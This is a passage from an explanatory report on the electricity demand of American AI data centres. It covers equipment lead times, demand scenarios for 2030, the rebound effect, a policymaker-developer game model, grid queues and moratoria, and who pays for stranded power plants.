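| Chips | about 6 months | 3–6 years |
| Data centre | 2–3 years | up to 40 years for the building |
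| Transformer | 2–3 years | 30–40 years |
| Gas plant | about 5 years for the turbine | 30–40 years |
| Grid connection, with any new lines | up to 5–10 years | 40 years or more |
| Nuclear plant | about 10 years | 60 years or more |

The nuclear figure reflects recent American experience. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia each took over ten years from first concrete to commercial operation.

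Uncertainty about demand grows with the lead time. If power demand grows between 2.2-fold and 2.9-fold a year, the range Epoch AI expects for the largest training runs, the high forecast is 15% above the low one after six months, 1.7 times the low one after two years, four times after five and sixteen times after ten. These figures assume that each trend continues smoothly, so they don't account for any change in the process that produces AI progress. With a five-year wait, a turbine arriving now would have been ordered in late 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

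Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Five more years at that pace would mean six doublings, or a 64-fold increase.

An AI company still has good reason to secure power before it is sure of needing it. The IEA puts the cost of an advanced AI data centre, including its chips, at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, or $40–50 billion for 1 GW. That is five to ten times the cost of a nuclear plant of the same size. If spending were split between chips and buildings as Alphabet's is, and the chips lasted six years, the site would have to earn about $9 billion a year after running costs to return 10%. Its electricity, at $100 per megawatt-hour, would cost only $0.7 billion a year.

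Suppose that keeping a spare gigawatt available costs an AI company $1 billion a year, and that needing it but not having it would leave finished equipment idle and lose the company $9 billion of earnings. The spare capacity is worth having if the chance of needing it is above one in nine. A utility faces a different calculation, because it doesn't share in the $9 billion and may own the power plant for decades after the AI company has left.

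### Demand under three futures

A plan to supply 50 GW to American AI data centres in 2030 is about right if AI keeps improving along a power law and spending follows the trend. In that case, power grows 1.6-fold a year and chips become 1.4 times as efficient each year, so physical compute grows 2.2-fold a year, or about 54-fold in five years. If a constant share of that compute goes to training, the reducible loss falls by about 45% at a power-law exponent of 0.15, before any gain from better algorithms.

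In the second future, a new method cuts the compute needed for each result to a fifth. If lower prices raise use only 2.2-fold, demand falls to 22 GW. In the third, AI that can do research or run whole projects makes compute more valuable, so customers want three times as much at the same price. The multiples in both cases are invented.

| Future | Power wanted in 2030 | Energy at 80% use | Compared with a 50 GW plan |
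|---|---|---|---|
| Steady power-law scaling | 50 GW | 350 TWh | Enough |
| Less compute per result | 22 GW | 157 TWh | 28 GW spare |
| More valuable compute | 150 GW | 1,050 TWh | 100 GW short |

The third future would probably bring a chip shortage rather than 150 GW of running data centres, and extra power plants wouldn't help until the chips arrived. Analysts cited by the IEA estimate that memory factories can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year worldwide through 2027. If half went to the United States, the country would have around 30 GW by the end of 2027 and would need another 40 GW in each of the next three years to reach 150 GW.

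In the second future, other customers could use some of the spare power. The Berkeley forecast implies that American demand outside data centres will grow by roughly 130 TWh a year. The spare 28 GW could produce about 196 TWh a year, enough to cover a year and a half of that growth. This works only if the plants are connected to the grid and near the new customers, and if utilities haven't already built other plants for them.

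### Whether efficiency raises total use

In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal, because cheaper steam power would find more uses. This is the extreme form of the rebound effect, in which extra use cancels some of the saving from greater efficiency. If each result takes A times less compute, and use rises by a factor of A^e, then

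change in total compute = A^(e − 1)

The exponent e measures how strongly use responds to lower cost. In the second future, A is 5 and e is 0.5, so demand falls from 50 GW to 22 GW. If e were 1, demand would stay at 50 GW, and if e were 1.5, it would rise to 112 GW. Depending on e, the same breakthrough could leave the country with idle power plants or too few of them.

Recent data appear to show a strong rebound. The IEA says the energy used for each AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. If the mix of tasks had stayed the same, that increase would have required about 15 times as many tasks. Major AI providers reported only three times as many users and five times as much revenue. A shift towards tasks that use more energy probably explains much of the difference. By the IEA's indicative estimates, a medium-sized model uses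 about 0.05 watt-hours of chip electricity for a text answer, while an agent that reasons through several steps uses about 50 watt-hours.

These figures don't show how much of the growth came from lower costs. Better models would have attracted users anyway, and agents can do work that chatbots couldn't do at any price. Chips are also too scarce to meet demand, so operators reuse any chip that an efficiency gain frees, and electricity use depends mainly on how many chips they have installed. The rebound could weaken once supply catches up. A better test would be to cut the price of an unchanged model when chips are plentiful and measure how much more people use it.

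*Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* finds that efficiency substantially reduces electricity demand, but its main scenarios assume that a 1% fall in price raises use by only 0.7%. In those scenarios, increased use therefore cannot cancel out all the savings (a full rebound), however much efficiency improves.

### The "Power Couple?" model

Cheap power might also encourage developers to build more capable models. Gui and Dai (2026), in *Power Couple?*, study this as a game between a policymaker and an AI developer. The policymaker first decides how much renewable capacity to dedicate to AI. The developer then chooses a capability level x between 0 and 1, where 1 is the most that current methods can achieve. In simplified notation,

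value to customers = v × x^m

energy needed = k × x^n

In the model, renewable electricity is cheaper than fossil power but limited, so the developer uses it first and buys fossil power for the rest. If m is at least as large as n, value keeps up with energy needs as capability rises. Gui and Dai call this market-led scaling. If m is smaller than n, energy needs outgrow value, and they call this resource-led scaling.

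In this example, renewable energy costs 1 per unit and fossil energy costs 2. A model at the frontier needs one unit of energy and is worth 1.5. With n = 2, the table compares m = 3 with m = 1 and shows energy as a percentage of what the frontier model needs.

| Renewable supply | Market-led: total energy (fossil part) | Resource-led: total energy (fossil part) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% (0%) | 14% (4%) |
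| 50% | 50% (0%) | 50% (0%) |
| 60% | 100% (40%) | 56% (0%) |
| 100% | 100% (0%) | 56% (0%) |

With market-led scaling, the developer builds nothing until renewable supply reaches about 44% of the frontier model's needs, because a weaker model would be worth less than its electricity. Between 44% and about 59%, the developer builds a smaller model and runs it entirely on renewables. Above 59%, building the frontier model becomes more profitable, even with expensive fossil power, so electricity demand jumps to 100% of that model's needs. With resource-led scaling, demand rises smoothly and then stops rising.

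The policymaker also cares about climate damage, which AI can reduce by improving forecasts and disaster response. As the damage worsens, market-led scaling can produce an "adaptation trap", in which the policymaker provides enough renewable power to make frontier AI worthwhile but not enough to replace the fossil power it uses. Under resource-led scaling, worsening damage can lead to AI that runs entirely on renewables. Gui and Dai suggest that market-led scaling may apply near today's frontier, though nobody has measured m and n there.

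The jump is the most useful result for anyone planning power supply, because past demand can be a poor guide to how much demand new supply will attract. But electricity costs matter less to most AI companies than the model suggests. If each unit of compute also costs 10 for chips and buildings, cutting the electricity cost from 2 to 1 only lowers the total from 12 to 11, which changes few decisions. In the model, fossil supply also expands as soon as a developer wants it. In practice, turbines take five years to obtain, so the date when power becomes available may matter more than its price.

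### Queues, shortages and moratoria in 2026

In Texas, the queue of large customers waiting for a grid connection grew from 63 GW in December 2024 to over 230 GW in January 2026. The state's record peak demand is 85 GW. Data centres made up about three quarters of the 2024 queue. Developers will never build many of these projects, and the IEA warns against using such queues as forecasts. The requests still slow connections for everyone, because the grid operator has to study each one.

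Many developers plan to avoid the queue by generating their own power. E&E News' *Data centers' share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* cites research finding that a third of planned American data centres would do so, mostly with gas. According to the IEA, about a fifth of the American on-site gas projects have started clearing land or building. A site without a grid connection needs spare generators for breakdowns and sudden changes in load, so it has to install 30% to 70% more capacity than it uses. The extra capacity adds to demand for gas turbines, which are already scarce.

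Electrical transformers may be an even tighter limit. The IEA puts the average wait at two to three years, but Horton (2026), a former British energy official, writes in *AI is going to run out of power* that high-voltage transformers have recently taken five years or more. Horton also cites a Bloomberg finding that only a third of the 12 GW of large data-centre campuses due in 2026 were under construction.

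*The Rise of “Watt’s Law”*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that power now sets the upper limit on new AI compute. In its formula, AI capability grows with available power multiplied by the efficiency of the whole system. The formula is a reasonable way to estimate how many tokens a data centre can produce, but it is a weaker guide to capability, because under a power law ten times as many operations lower the reducible loss by only about 30%. The shortage of memory chips also limits new compute, and the IEA expects it to last at least until the end of 2027.

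Public opposition can stop projects that have both chips and power. It blocked or delayed 20 American projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025, according to a count cited by the IEA. Horton reports that New York state has since placed a moratorium on new data centres, and that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a federal one for sites above 20 megawatts. At 1.8 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, a site at that limit could run about 11,000 chips.

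A state moratorium mostly moves demand elsewhere, while a federal one would limit the national total. Even without new bans, growth will be very uneven. EPRI expects data centres to use between 39% and 57% of Virginia's electricity by 2030, and thinks their share could pass 20% in seven more states. Even if a national forecast is exactly right, one utility could end up short of power and another with too much.

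### Who pays if demand falls short

Suppose a utility builds a $2.5 billion gas plant for a data centre and plans to recover the cost evenly over 30 years. If the data centre closes after ten years, about $1.7 billion of the cost will still be unrecovered. If a million households covered that over the next 20 years, each would pay $83 a year, before interest. Households might pay less if the utility could sell the power to someone else, or if regulators made its shareholders absorb part of the loss.

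A contract can put more of the risk on the AI company. If the data centre had to pay its share for 20 years whether or not it used the power, the unpaid amount would fall by half. Such long guarantees suit power plants, but an AI company that expects its methods to change will be reluctant to make them. Anthropic's planned data-centre leases, by comparison, last five years. The IEA says electricity tariffs can allocate the costs of new plants and grid upgrades fairly, but it leaves policymakers to decide who should pay.

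When a developer builds its own gas plant, the developer and its lenders take most of the loss. The plant may be hard to sell because it can't serve other customers without the grid connection the developer was trying to avoid. Flexible connections reduce the amount at risk. A data centre that agrees to draw less from the grid at peak times, or to switch to batteries, can often connect sooner, and the utility can put off building some of the capacity needed only at those times.

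Equipment makers have lost money on such a boom before. Power companies added more than 200 GW of plants to American grids between 2000 and 2005, but the demand they expected did not come. By 2005, ABB, one of the largest transformer manufacturers, was closing factories and cutting 10% of its transformer staff. Horton thinks manufacturers are right to fear a repeat. AI companies that want manufacturers to expand sooner may have to pay deposits or guarantee orders years before they know how much power they will use.
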